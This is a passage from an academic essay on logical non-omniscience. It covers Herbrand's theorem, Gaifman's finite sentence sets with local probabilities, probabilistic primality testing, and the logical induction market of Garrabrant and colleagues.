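| for every y, 2 + S(y) = S(2 + y) | 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) |
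| for every x, x + 0 = x | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 + 0 = 2 | S(2 + 0) = 3 |
| 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) and S(2 + 0) = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 + 1 = 3 | S(2 + 1) = 4 |
| 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) and S(2 + 1) = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The top four conditionals are instantiations, and the bottom four are about identity. The agent can work down the table using only "and" and "if". The ten prime sentences give a truth table with 1,024 rows. Both axioms and all eight conditionals are true in only one row, and 2 + 2 = 4 is also true in that row.

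Enderton's identity axioms contain variables, so deriving the bottom four conditionals from them takes more instantiations. The previous section considered an agent that already has the laws of identity for all named numbers, and such an agent needs only the top four.

### Herbrand's theorem

This calculation used only three instances of the quantified axioms: 2 + 0 = 2, 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) and 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1). It illustrates a general result that goes back to Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis. Buss's *On Herbrand's Theorem* considers axioms whose only quantifiers are "for every" at the front. If a quantifier-free sentence follows from such axioms, it is a tautological consequence of finitely many instances of the axioms and the laws of identity.

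Textbooks usually state Herbrand's theorem for existential sentences, which begin with "for some" and contain no other kind of quantifier. Such a sentence, if it doesn't mention identity, is valid exactly when some finite disjunction of its instances is a tautology. (A disjunction joins sentences with "or".) Here is an example:

for some x, if x is lucky, then S(x) is lucky

This is valid, but no single instance is a tautology. "If 0 is lucky, then 1 is lucky" could be false, and so could "if 1 is lucky, then 2 is lucky". But they can't both be false, because the first is false only if 1 is not lucky, and that makes the second true. So their disjunction is a tautology, even though nobody can say which disjunct is true without knowing which numbers are lucky.

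Each instance implies the existential sentence, so if some disjunction of instances is a tautology, the existential sentence is valid. For the converse, suppose no finite disjunction of instances is a tautology. Then any finite collection of instances can be false together, so by compactness some assignment makes all the instances false. This assignment defines a world whose objects are the names, each naming itself. Nothing in this world satisfies the condition, so the existential sentence is false there and therefore not valid. With identity, this construction can fail because two names may have to stand for one object, so Buss adds instances of the identity laws.

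The existential version also covers reasoning from generalizations. "If everything is F, then C" is equivalent to "for some x, if x is F, then C". By the theorem, this is valid exactly when finitely many instances of "everything is F" tautologically imply C.

Herbrand's own theorem covered all first-order sentences, including those that mix "every" and "some", but it is hard to state correctly. Badano (2025), in *Herbrand's Theorem*, shows that a version published in 1956 would imply that every linear order has a least element, which is false of the integers. Buss describes how to avoid the difficulty by introducing new function symbols. For example, "for every x there is a larger y" becomes "for every x, f(x) is larger than x", where f picks out a suitable y. Instances of the new sentence contain no quantifiers.

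### No bound on the number of instances

The weakness of propositional closure therefore lies in the base. Given the right instances, an agent that knows only the rules for the connectives can derive any quantifier-free consequence of its axioms, but it has no way to tell how many instances it will need.

Suppose there were a computable function that took the length of an existential sentence and gave a limit on the number of instances needed to prove it. There would still be infinitely many names to try, so it isn't obvious that the limit would help. But Buss, following Herbrand, explains why it would. Whether a disjunction is a tautology depends only on which of its atomic parts are the same sentence. Take two instances of the example, with names t and u still to be chosen:

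(if t is lucky, then S(t) is lucky) or (if u is lucky, then S(u) is lucky)

This is a tautology if "S(t) is lucky" and "u is lucky" are the same sentence, so the agent should choose S(t) for u. Taking 0 for t gives the instances for 0 and 1. For a fixed number of instances, there are only finitely many patterns of matching parts. A procedure called unification finds names that produce a given pattern or shows that there are none. For example, it rejects a pattern that requires t and S(t) to be the same name.

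There is no computable limit. If there were, an algorithm could decide whether a given existential sentence is valid by trying every pattern up to the limit. No algorithm can do that, because the method of new function symbols turns any question about first-order validity into one about an existential sentence. For logic with identity, Voda and Komara (1995) proved in *On Herbrand Skeletons* that even when the number of instances is given, there is no computable bound on the size of the names the agent may need.

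If the agent already has a first-order proof, Buss can bound the number of instances needed, but for a proof with just two inferences of the kind he counts, the bound is 2^65536. He notes that the growth rate of such bounds can't be improved much, so in the worst cases, replacing quantifiers with instances turns a short proof into one too long for anyone to write down. A mild example is 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. The obvious calculation from the addition axioms uses 1,001 instances, but someone who has proved by induction that 0 + x = x for every x needs only one instance of that theorem.

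### Finite and infinite bases

The propositional closure of a finite base is always decidable, but the closure of an infinite base can be undecidable. The logical axioms, for example, are an infinite set. An algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is one of them, but no algorithm can decide whether a sentence follows from them by truth tables, because the sentences that do are exactly those provable in first-order logic.

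The agent can still discover every member of the closure eventually. Enderton's method is to list the base as S₁, S₂ and so on, then check whether a sentence follows from nothing, from S₁, from S₁ and S₂, and so on. If the sentence follows from the whole base, then by compactness it follows from some finite part of the list, which the search will reach. If it doesn't follow, the search never ends, like a search for a first-order proof that doesn't exist.

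The earlier argument for excluding quantifier reasoning, that propositional logic is decidable, works only for agents whose bases are finite, or infinite but manageable.

### Who supplies the instances?

A defender of propositional closure can use these results to answer the opacity objection. If the agent can't infer 0 + 0 = 0, the modeler has left a sentence out of its base and should put it in. The modeler can add only some instances, so the agent can know that 2 + 2 = 4 and still doubt that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Restricting instances also avoids Gaifman's objection to limits on the length of proofs, because tautological consequence is transitive whatever the base contains.

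The base was supposed to contain only the sentences the agent explicitly accepts, but the person asked for 4,817 + 0 never accepted a conditional about 4,817. A model that adds the conditional when someone asks the question is in effect applying universal instantiation. If the model instead adds all the logical axioms in advance, Mersenne's beliefs become contradictory again, so the model implies that he believes everything.

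So the objection now depends on which instances the agent has. One simple policy is to instantiate the axioms with the names that occur in the question. This works for 2 + 2 = 4, since 0, 1 and 2 are all parts of the expressions in it. But no computable policy can work for every question. If one always produced a sufficient finite set of instances, a truth table would settle every question of first-order validity. Any policy the agent could follow must therefore leave out some consequences, as a model of limited knowledge should.

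The number of instances a proof needs roughly measures how remote its conclusion is. Proving 2 + 2 = 4 takes three instances of the Peano axioms. Checking Cole's multiplication from the same axioms takes about 150 billion billion. A limit between these numbers would explain how Mersenne could add small numbers and still be wrong about 2^67 − 1. But it would also imply that nobody could check Cole's result in a few minutes, which anyone who knows long multiplication can do. Long multiplication uses general facts about decimal digits, and each instance of those facts replaces a great many instances of the Peano axioms. The right limit therefore depends on which generalizations the agent has already learned.

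The count also leaves out the search for the right names. *Lesson 6, automated theorem proving*, a set of lecture slides, divides the proof of a theorem into finding suitable names and proving a propositional tautology. Cole's existential claim is that two numbers greater than 1 have the product 2^67 − 1. The names he needed were those of the two factors, and finding them was the hard part.

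## Gaifman's finite sets of sentences

A model can also specify which instances an agent has by listing every sentence the agent can consider. Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, represents an agent's perspective as a finite set of sentences. A proof counts for the agent only if it is local, meaning that every line belongs to the set.

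Three sentences are enough for a local proof that 0 + 0 = 0:

- for every x, x + 0 = x
- if for every x, x + 0 = x, then 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 0 = 0

The generalization is an axiom of arithmetic, the conditional is an axiom of logic, and the equation follows from them by modus ponens. If the set lacks the conditional, there is no local proof of the equation, even though the agent can still consider both the generalization and the equation.

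A local proof can have any number of lines, so Gaifman's limit doesn't break transitivity the way a limit on steps does. But no proof needs to repeat a line, so in a set of N sentences no proof needs more than N lines. If modus ponens is the only rule, the agent can find everything that has a local proof by marking the axioms in the set, then marking any sentence B in the set whenever "A" and "if A then B" are both marked, until there is nothing new to mark. For 1,000 sentences this takes at most 1,000 rounds, as long as the agent can recognize axioms.

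### Probabilities inside the set

The agent gives each sentence in its set a probability from 0 to 1, subject to these conditions:

- If A has a local proof, P(A) = 1.
- If "if A then B" has a local proof, P(A) ≤ P(B).
- If "not both A and B" has a local proof, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Each condition applies only when the set contains the sentences it mentions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives similar conditions in which any proof from a version of Peano arithmetic counts, regardless of which sentences appear in it. An agent that meets those conditions is certain of every theorem, including those nobody will ever prove, whereas Gaifman's agent has to be certain only of theorems with local proofs.

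Suppose that "if A then B" and "if B then C" have local proofs, but "if A then C" has none because it is not in the set. P(A) still can't be greater than P(C), because P(A) can't be greater than P(B) and P(B) can't be greater than P(C). Gaifman therefore counts A as implying C whenever a chain of locally provable conditionals leads from A to C, which makes implication transitive by definition. Two sentences that imply each other are equivalent and must have the same probability, and the classes of equivalent sentences make up the local algebra.

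A small set can lack sentences needed to show that someone's probabilities are inconsistent. Carol gave probability 0.3 to each of A and B, and 0.8 to "A or B". The usual proof that she is wrong splits "A or B" into two mutually exclusive cases, A and "B and not A". If "B and not A" is not in her set, the conditions above may not rule out her probabilities.

Gaifman's second version fills the gaps by closing the set under the connectives. If A and B are in the set, so are "not A", "A and B" and every other compound of them. This makes the set infinite, but its sentences have only finitely many prime parts, so a finite truth table covers them all. The set contains every tautology built from these parts, so a sentence has a local proof exactly when it is a tautological consequence of the axioms in the set. The argument for this equivalence is the same one that shows modus ponens is sufficient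 as the only rule of first-order logic.

The second version is therefore propositional closure whose base is all the axioms of logic and arithmetic that the set's prime sentences can express. It also avoids the opacity objection for every instance the set contains. If "for every x, x + 0 = x" and "0 + 0 = 0" are both in the set, then so is the conditional that connects them, and the agent must be certain that 0 + 0 = 0.

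### Terms that are too long

Closing the set makes the agent omniscient about the connectives. Gaifman thinks the more important limit comes from restricting the instances of quantified sentences. An agent can be certain that x + 0 = x for every x and that instantiation is a valid rule, but still not apply the rule to some term because it is too long. The resulting instance is not in its set.

The second version forbids being less confident of an instance than of its generalization when both sentences are in the set, but an instance outside the set has no probability at all. The ignorance affects the probabilities of sentences in the set whose proofs use missing instances. Mersenne could consider "2^67 − 1 is prime" without considering any sentence about 193,707,721. As long as the set contains no other refutation, his claim can have any probability.

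Elga and Rayo (2021) conclude in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that no single assignment of probabilities can respect all the obvious entailments and only those, because obvious steps can form chains whose overall entailment is not obvious. Gaifman accepts that an agent who respects each step of a chain inside the set must also respect the overall entailment. He avoids this result for longer chains, which eventually pass through a sentence outside the set. Since the set is finite, however, some obvious entailments also cross its boundary, and the agent need not respect them. If the set has instances of an axiom for numerals of up to thirty digits, the agent cannot draw the same inference for a numeral of thirty-one digits, although it is no harder.

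### Is 2^400 − 593 prime?

Gaifman's example is the number t = 2^400 − 593, which has 121 digits. The agent's set contains the statement that t has no divisors except 1 and t, but only a few of its instances, such as "3 does not divide t". To prove the statement by trial division, the agent would have to try divisors up to the square root of t, which is about 1.6 × 10^60. Much shorter proofs of primality exist, but if their lines are also missing from the set, the agent can give "t is prime" any probability between 0 and 1.

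It can also collect evidence by using a random test that Michael Rabin developed from earlier work by Gary Miller. For this t, the test goes as follows:

1. Pick a number b at random from 1 to t − 1.
2. Raise b to the power (t − 1)/2 and find the remainder on division by t. Repeated squaring does this in fewer than 800 multiplications.
3. If t is prime, the remainder has to be 1 or t − 1. Any other remainder proves that t is composite.

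If (t − 1)/2 were even, the test would need further steps. For the composite number 15, only 1 and 14 of the fourteen possible choices of b leave a remainder of 1 or 14 when raised to the seventh power and divided by 15. The other twelve show that 15 is composite. Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the choices fail to reveal that a composite number is composite.

Suppose t passes ten tests with independently chosen numbers. If t is composite, the probability of this is at most (1/4)^10 = 2^−20, or about one in a million. It is tempting to conclude that t has at most one chance in a million of being composite. But 2^−20 limits the probability of passing if t is composite, and the agent wants the probability that t is composite if it passes. To get from one to the other, it needs a prior probability that t is prime. Gaifman assumes a prior of at least 1/1000. In the worst case, the prior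 is exactly 1/1000 and each test misses a composite number exactly a quarter of the time. A prime always passes, so by Bayes's theorem:

P(composite given ten passes) = (0.999 × 2^−20) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 2^−20) ≈ 0.00095

This is just below 2^−10, which is about 0.00098. The probability that t is prime is therefore above 1 − 2^−10.

It may help to imagine a billion numbers, a million of them prime. All the primes pass ten tests, and so do about 953 of the 999 million composites. Of the numbers that pass, roughly one in 1,050 is composite. The tests are equally reliable in every row of the following table, but the conclusion depends heavily on the prior:

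| Prior probability that t is prime | Highest probability that t is composite after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 1/277 | about 1 in 3,800 |
| 1/1,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 1/10,000,000 | about 9 in 10 |

The figure of 1/277 comes from the prime number theorem, which says that about one in every ln t numbers near t is prime. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, describes this as an argument from symmetry, like giving each odd digit the same probability when all we know about the 10^100th digit of π is that it is odd. The argument treats t as a typical number of its size. Gaifman's 1/1000 is lower and so more cautious.

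The error rate of a quarter also relies on symmetry. It applies to a random choice of b, but once the agent has picked a particular number, arithmetic determines whether that number would show t to be composite if t were composite. The agent can keep using the figure only if no sentence in its set distinguishes the number it picked from the others. An agent that knew every consequence of the axioms would have no use for the calculation, because t is prime and the agent would be certain of that before running any test.

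MacFie, who doesn't discuss Gaifman, doubts that uncertainty about a single question like this one makes sense, because the best answer to a single mathematical question is its truth value, and a program could have that built in. He proposes instead to evaluate methods that assign probabilities to a whole class of questions, for instance by their average error over all inputs of a given length. For example, one can check how well the method "run ten tests and apply Bayes's theorem" does on 400-bit numbers in general. This is a good way to check whether the agent's probabilities are useful, and Gaifman's conditions don't provide one. But I don't think it makes uncertainty about a single question meaningless. Someone who has to bet on t can't use an answer she doesn't have, so it still makes sense to ask what odds she should accept given what she has in view.

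MacFie also points out that uncertainty accumulates when mathematicians combine uncertain results. If 710 independent results each have probability 1 − 2^−10, the probability that they are all true is only about one half. Proved theorems don't have this problem, since their conjunction is as certain as the theorems themselves. More tests would help, as each one divides the bound on the error by four.

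### What fixes the set

Gaifman's conditions specify how an agent should assign probabilities once it has a set of sentences, but they don't determine the set. One could include every sentence up to a certain length, which is precise but makes the set too large. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^39 strings of 30 symbols. Even if only a tiny fraction of them are sentences, no one could look through them all, and the agent would count as knowing everything that has a local proof among them.

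One could instead include only the sentences a person has considered. The set is then much smaller, and Cole's achievement is easy to describe. He added the factors and the lines of the multiplication to his set as he worked, and his audience added them when he presented the result. But this doesn't explain how he found the factors, because Gaifman's conditions don't specify which sentence to consider next.

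Gaifman admits that assuming the agent finds every local proof is an idealization. How serious it is depends on the version. In the unclosed set, the marking procedure is fast if the set is small enough to write down, so the agent only has to be careful. After closure under the connectives, an agent with 300 prime sentences again needs a table of 2^300 rows. Gaifman had objected that Garber's approach doesn't model limited resources, but his own closed version doesn't either. The unclosed version is more realistic about effort but constrains probability less, as in Carol's example.

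In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring mention Gaifman's work as related to Garber's. They argue against Garber that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning in their language, and that restricting the language doesn't capture this. The criticism applies to Gaifman too, though less directly. His set of sentences can include a premise and a conclusion but leave out the steps between them, so the restriction can represent reasoning the agent hasn't done. But it can't represent someone who has every line of a proof in front of her and hasn't noticed that together they prove the conclusion.

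Skipper and Bjerring limit the number of reasoning steps, which Gaifman refused to do. Their agent assigns probabilities to worlds, and a world can be any set of sentences, even an incomplete or inconsistent one. Suppose one world, with probability 0.7, contains just "if A then B" and "not B", and another, with probability 0.3, contains just "A". "Not A" is in neither world, so the agent's confidence in it is 0. One step of reasoning adds "not A" to the first world, and the agent's confidence can rise to 0.7. This represents the act of drawing a conclusion, which Gaifman's static set does not. But before the agent reasons, its probabilities can violate even the simplest laws of logic. Inference within a given number of steps is also not transitive, which Skipper and Bjerring accept as part of their solution.

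Elga and Rayo keep the laws of probability but give the agent several probability assignments, each for a different kind of situation. They compare two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "mt". Both can spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. The other has the information when someone asks about that word, but not when she looks at the puzzle. Gaifman's sets could model this too, if "'dreamt' ends in 'mt'" entered her set only when someone mentioned the word. But Gaifman's agent can also be uncertain whether t is prime while using a single assignment, whereas each of Elga and Rayo's assignments is fully coherent over possible worlds, so their agent's ignorance of logic has to come from the way its mind is divided.

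### When the set grows

An agent that thinks about new sentences gets a larger set, in which more proofs count as local. Suppose it gives "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability 0.9 and then adds the lines of Cole's multiplication to its set. The claim now has a local refutation, so its probability has to fall to 0. The agent can make this change by conditionalizing, the learning rule that Garber applied to entailments. In the closed version, it first extends its truth table to cover the new prime sentences and divides its old probabilities among the resulting rows. It then strikes out the rows that the new axioms exclude and rescales the rest. The probability of "2^67 − 1 is composite" rises from 0.1 to 1.

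This works only if the agent started with a positive probability, since conditionalizing never raises a probability of 0. Gaifman's conditions allow the agent to be certain that 2^67 − 1 is prime as long as the refutation is outside its set of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner avoids extreme probabilities when it has no proof, and a Gaifman agent that expects to enlarge its set has an obvious reason to do the same.

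A greater difficulty is how to divide the old probabilities among the new rows. Let an agent give Goldbach's conjecture probability 0.9, and suppose that it now considers ten instances, about ten large even numbers it hasn't checked. It might keep the 0.9 and give each instance at least that much. Or it might treat each instance as an even bet, independent of the conjecture and of the other instances, until it takes the logical connections into account. It then strikes out every row where the conjecture is true and an instance is false. The 0.9 for the conjecture shrinks to 0.9/1,024, while the 0.1 against it stays the same:

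P(conjecture) = (0.9/1,024) / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.009

The agent's confidence has fallen from 90 percent to less than 1 percent just because it listed ten cases, without checking any of them. This is absurd, but both results satisfy Gaifman's conditions for the larger set. The agent needs something beyond these conditions to recognize that a conjecture and its instances are not independent, even before it considers them together.

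In the closed version, the conjecture implies each instance in the set, so once the agent has verified an instance, the conjecture's new probability is its old probability divided by the instance's. For example, verifying an instance with probability 0.9 raises the conjecture's probability from 0.5 to about 0.56. MacFie recalls Gödel's example of the claim that for each n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π is not 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos asked for which n it would exceed 0.999. Gaifman's conditions don't determine this n, because it depends on how probable the agent considered each instance beforehand.

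Garrabrant and colleagues complain that proposals that let an agent ignore an implication until someone has proved it don't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof. Gaifman's conditions likewise don't determine the probabilities of sentences that the set can neither prove nor refute, and in the primality example he had to supply the prior of 1/1000 himself.

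## Logical induction: theorems supplied over time

Gaifman's conditions barely constrain the probability of an unproved sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues constrain it further by imagining a market. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and traders buy and sell shares in the sentences at these prices. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with limited computing power can keep making money while risking only a limited amount.

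Such a market needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in worlds that obey the rules for the connectives, the same worlds that define propositional closure.

### The list, the worlds and the traders

The market receives proved sentences from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues call a world propositionally consistent with a day's list if it makes every sentence on the list true. The propositional closure of the list is the set of sentences true in all such worlds, so the list serves as a base that grows over time.

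A trader is a program that specifies, for each day, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if it works out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can take more time on later days.

The number of shares a trader orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly would buy the sentence below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would make it stop trading. If its orders vary continuously, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

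A trader's net worth in a given world is the sum, over all its trades so far, of:

shares bought × (value of the sentence in that world − price paid)

The value is 1 or 0, and a sale counts as a negative purchase. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds that count on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

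The logical induction criterion is weaker than the requirement in the Dutch book argument. De Finetti's bookmaker may use any fact of logic, and a single guaranteed win is enough to show that someone is incoherent. In logical induction, the bookmaker has limited computing time and must be able to win an unlimited amount.

### Waiting for 0 + 0 = 0

Suppose that "for every x, x + 0 = x" is on the list from day 1, but that 0 + 0 = 0 joins it only on day 101, and nothing on the list connects the two before then. For the first hundred days, worlds that make the axiom true and 0 + 0 = 0 false still count. Let the price of 0 + 0 = 0 stay at 50 cents, and let a trader buy one share every day:

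| After day | Net worth where 0 + 0 = 0 is true | Net worth where 0 + 0 = 0 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 100 | +$50 | −$50 |
| 101 | +$50.50 | no such world counts |
| 1,000 | +$500 | no such world counts |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents forever. If the process never supplied the instance, the figure in the right-hand column would keep falling by 50 cents a day, and the trader would not exploit the market.

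The conditional "if x + 0 = x for every x, then 0 + 0 = 0" removes the same worlds as the equation 0 + 0 = 0, so the equation doesn't have to be on the list. In the standard example, the conditional comes before the equation because it is one line of the equation's three-line proof.

The same mechanism corrects the agent that gave a generalization probability 0.9 and one of its instances 0.1. A trader can copy the bookmaker's bets against the agent by selling the generalization and buying the instance. These bets can lose while worlds where the generalization is true and the instance is false still count. Once the conditional from the generalization to the instance is on the list, those worlds no longer count. The bets then win in every world that does, and the trader can repeat them every day.

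A simpler market would pay out on a sentence only when the process lists it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that such a market would be betting on provability. If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, shares in the sentence and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two must be true. Valuing shares by what they pay in each possible world avoids this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is listed, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every world not yet ruled out.

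### Learning ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They also prove that the limits are coherent. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, and if A and B provably exclude each other, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B.

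Good behavior in the limit is easy to achieve. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, describes a reasoner that searches through all proofs and gives each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof of that sentence, and probability 1 afterward.

A logical inductor does better, by a theorem called provability induction. If an efficient program writes out an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever that price was below, say, 95 cents, wait until the process had proved the theorem, make at least 5 cents and start again, never risking more than a dollar.

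The equations 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and so on form such a sequence. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the nth equation by day n, whether or not the equation is on the list. It can learn such patterns even when no general theorem covers them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the claim for n, but may take far longer than n days. The inductor still learns to believe the claim for n by day n.

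The theorem also applies to Mersenne's question. Édouard Lucas's test for numbers of the form 2^n − 1, as later refined by Derrick Lehmer, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. An efficient program can therefore list, for every n, whether 2^n − 1 is prime or composite. A logical inductor will eventually classify the nth of these numbers correctly by day n, without finding any factors. But the theorem doesn't imply that it will do this as early as day 67.

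A stronger version of the theorem covers relations between sentences, such as the implication from a generalization to one of its instances. Suppose an efficient program writes out pairs, each consisting of a generalization and one of its instances. As n grows, the day-n price of the nth generalization can't stay noticeably higher than the price of its instance, even if the conditional connecting them is not yet on the list.

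This is something like learning to instantiate, which Kripke's man with the raven couldn't do by accepting one more general statement. In the market, the skill comes from traders that remove a quantifier and put a name in place of the variable. These programs make money whenever the prices don't reflect the connection between a general statement and its instance.

When traders can find no pattern in a sequence of sentences, prices approach the frequency with which those sentences are true. Suppose the nth sentence claims that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far into the expansion that no efficient method predicts them. If no strategy available to the traders can select claims that are true at a rate other than one in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. The frequency of truth among similar sentences thus provides the prior that Gaifman had to supply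 himself.

### What holds on a given day

Provability induction sets no limit on how long the inductor takes to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. One could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary values and the result would still satisfy the definition, because traders can win only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days.

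The prices on a particular day can therefore violate even the rules for the logical connectives. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a possible day 17 on which "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent. Their algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any day, so it prices infinitely many tautologies at zero. The prices obey propositional logic only in the limit, although the worlds used to judge the traders obey it every day.

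Nor can anyone calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence S is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of S.
2. For smaller and smaller margins, look for a day after the named one on which the price of S is outside the margin.

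If S is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If S is not a theorem, the second search succeeds, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of S settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no such program exists.

The algorithm itself sets each day's prices in four steps:

1. Add one more trader from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader.
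2. Scale down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget in any world that counts.
3. Combine the traders into one, with less weight on later traders and larger budgets.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that the search will succeed. The combined trader's total gain stays below $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

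Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They also call the algorithm impractical. Its last step is a brute-force search, and the budget step, as they describe it, checks truth assignments to the prime sentences involved, which can take as much computation as a full truth table. The requirement to run in polynomial time applies only to the traders, not to the reasoner that sets the prices.

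These limits matter for proposed applications. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs that must predict whether another program will cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and an unfinished search gives a version with a limited budget no information. The survey presents logical induction as a way to assign a probability while the search continues. But the program has to act on a particular day, and the theorems don't guarantee that the probability assigned that day is accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which cites logical induction as a precedent, instead proposes training language models against bettors with limited powers.

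### Three grades of coherence

The probabilities an agent gives to generalizations can be more or less tightly constrained. Propositional coherence requires only that they come from assigning weights to worlds that obey the connectives. First-order coherence also gives probability 1 to everything provable from the axioms with the rules for "all" and "some". The third and strictest grade adds a condition that Gaifman stated in 1964:

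P(for every x, F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n))

For example, let "lucky" be a new word that the axioms of arithmetic don't mention, and suppose that the probability that the numbers from 0 to n are all lucky falls toward 0.5 as n grows. The three grades then differ as follows:

| Grade | Probability that every number is lucky | Can a program compute such probabilities? | Does a logical inductor for arithmetic reach it? |
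|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | anything from 0 to 1 | yes | in the limit |
| First-order | at most 0.5 | only as a limit | in the limit |
| Gaifman's condition | exactly 0.5 | not even as a limit | no |

First-order coherence allows a probability below 0.5 because the Peano axioms can't exclude worlds with "non-standard" numbers that no numeral names. In such a world, 0, 1, 2 and so on can all be lucky while some non-standard number is not. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that Gaifman's condition follows if every world contains only the ordinary numbers. This makes the condition natural, since "every number is lucky" seems to mean only that 0 is lucky, 1 is lucky, and so on.

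The same paper proves that no program can compute first-order coherent probabilities for arithmetic. If one could, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a collection while keeping the collection's joint probability above 0. The collection would be a consistent theory that includes the Peano axioms and proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a theory. A logical inductor's prices are computable, so they can't be first-order coherent on any day.

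*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* argues that probabilities a program reaches only in the limit are useless in practice, because nobody can tell at any stage how close the program is to them. Provability induction partly answers this objection, since it gives high prices to some theorems long before their proofs arrive, though nobody knows when it starts to do so. The paper suggests that a weaker requirement might be enough: an agent that has learned A and "if A then B" must be certain of B. But every propositionally coherent agent already meets this requirement, including the one that accepts that x + 0 = x for every x but doubts that 0 + 0 = 0.

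Gaifman's condition is much harder to satisfy. Combined with first-order coherence, it settles every question in arithmetic:

1. The Peano axioms prove every true quantifier-free sentence and refute every false one, so these sentences have probability 1 or 0.
2. Take a generalization about such sentences. If all its instances are true, every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, so the generalization does too. If an instance is false, the generalization has probability 0.
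3. "For some x, F(x)" is the negation of a generalization, so its probability is also 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
4. The same reasoning then applies to sentences with one more quantifier, and so on.

An agent that satisfies the condition is therefore certain of every arithmetical truth, including those the axioms can't prove. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Formulas can define anything a program computes, even in the limit, so no program can compute these probabilities or converge to them. In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed requiring definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that this leaves out the arithmetical sentences that made the language worth having. Garrabrant and colleagues report a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that Gaifman's condition rules out any computable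 approximation even with a very weak form of coherence, as long as the agent avoids certainty about unproved sentences.

The consistency of arithmetic shows how a logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition. If the Peano axioms are consistent, they prove for each n that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols. The inductor's price for each of these claims approaches $1, and so does its price for any finite conjunction of them. Gaifman's condition would require the price of "the Peano axioms are consistent" to approach $1 too. But the axioms neither prove nor refute that sentence, so its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. A trader can't profit by buying it, because worlds in which it is false are never ruled out and the trader's possible losses grow with every purchase.

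### How much the delay cures

A logical inductor overcomes opacity only if the deductive process supplies the quantifier reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in a footnote that the process must list the axioms of first-order logic, including the instantiation axioms. If it listed only the Peano axioms, worlds in which 0 + 0 = 0 is false would never be ruled out, and the price of 0 + 0 = 0 would settle below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database, and these mathematicians have to know how to instantiate quantified statements.

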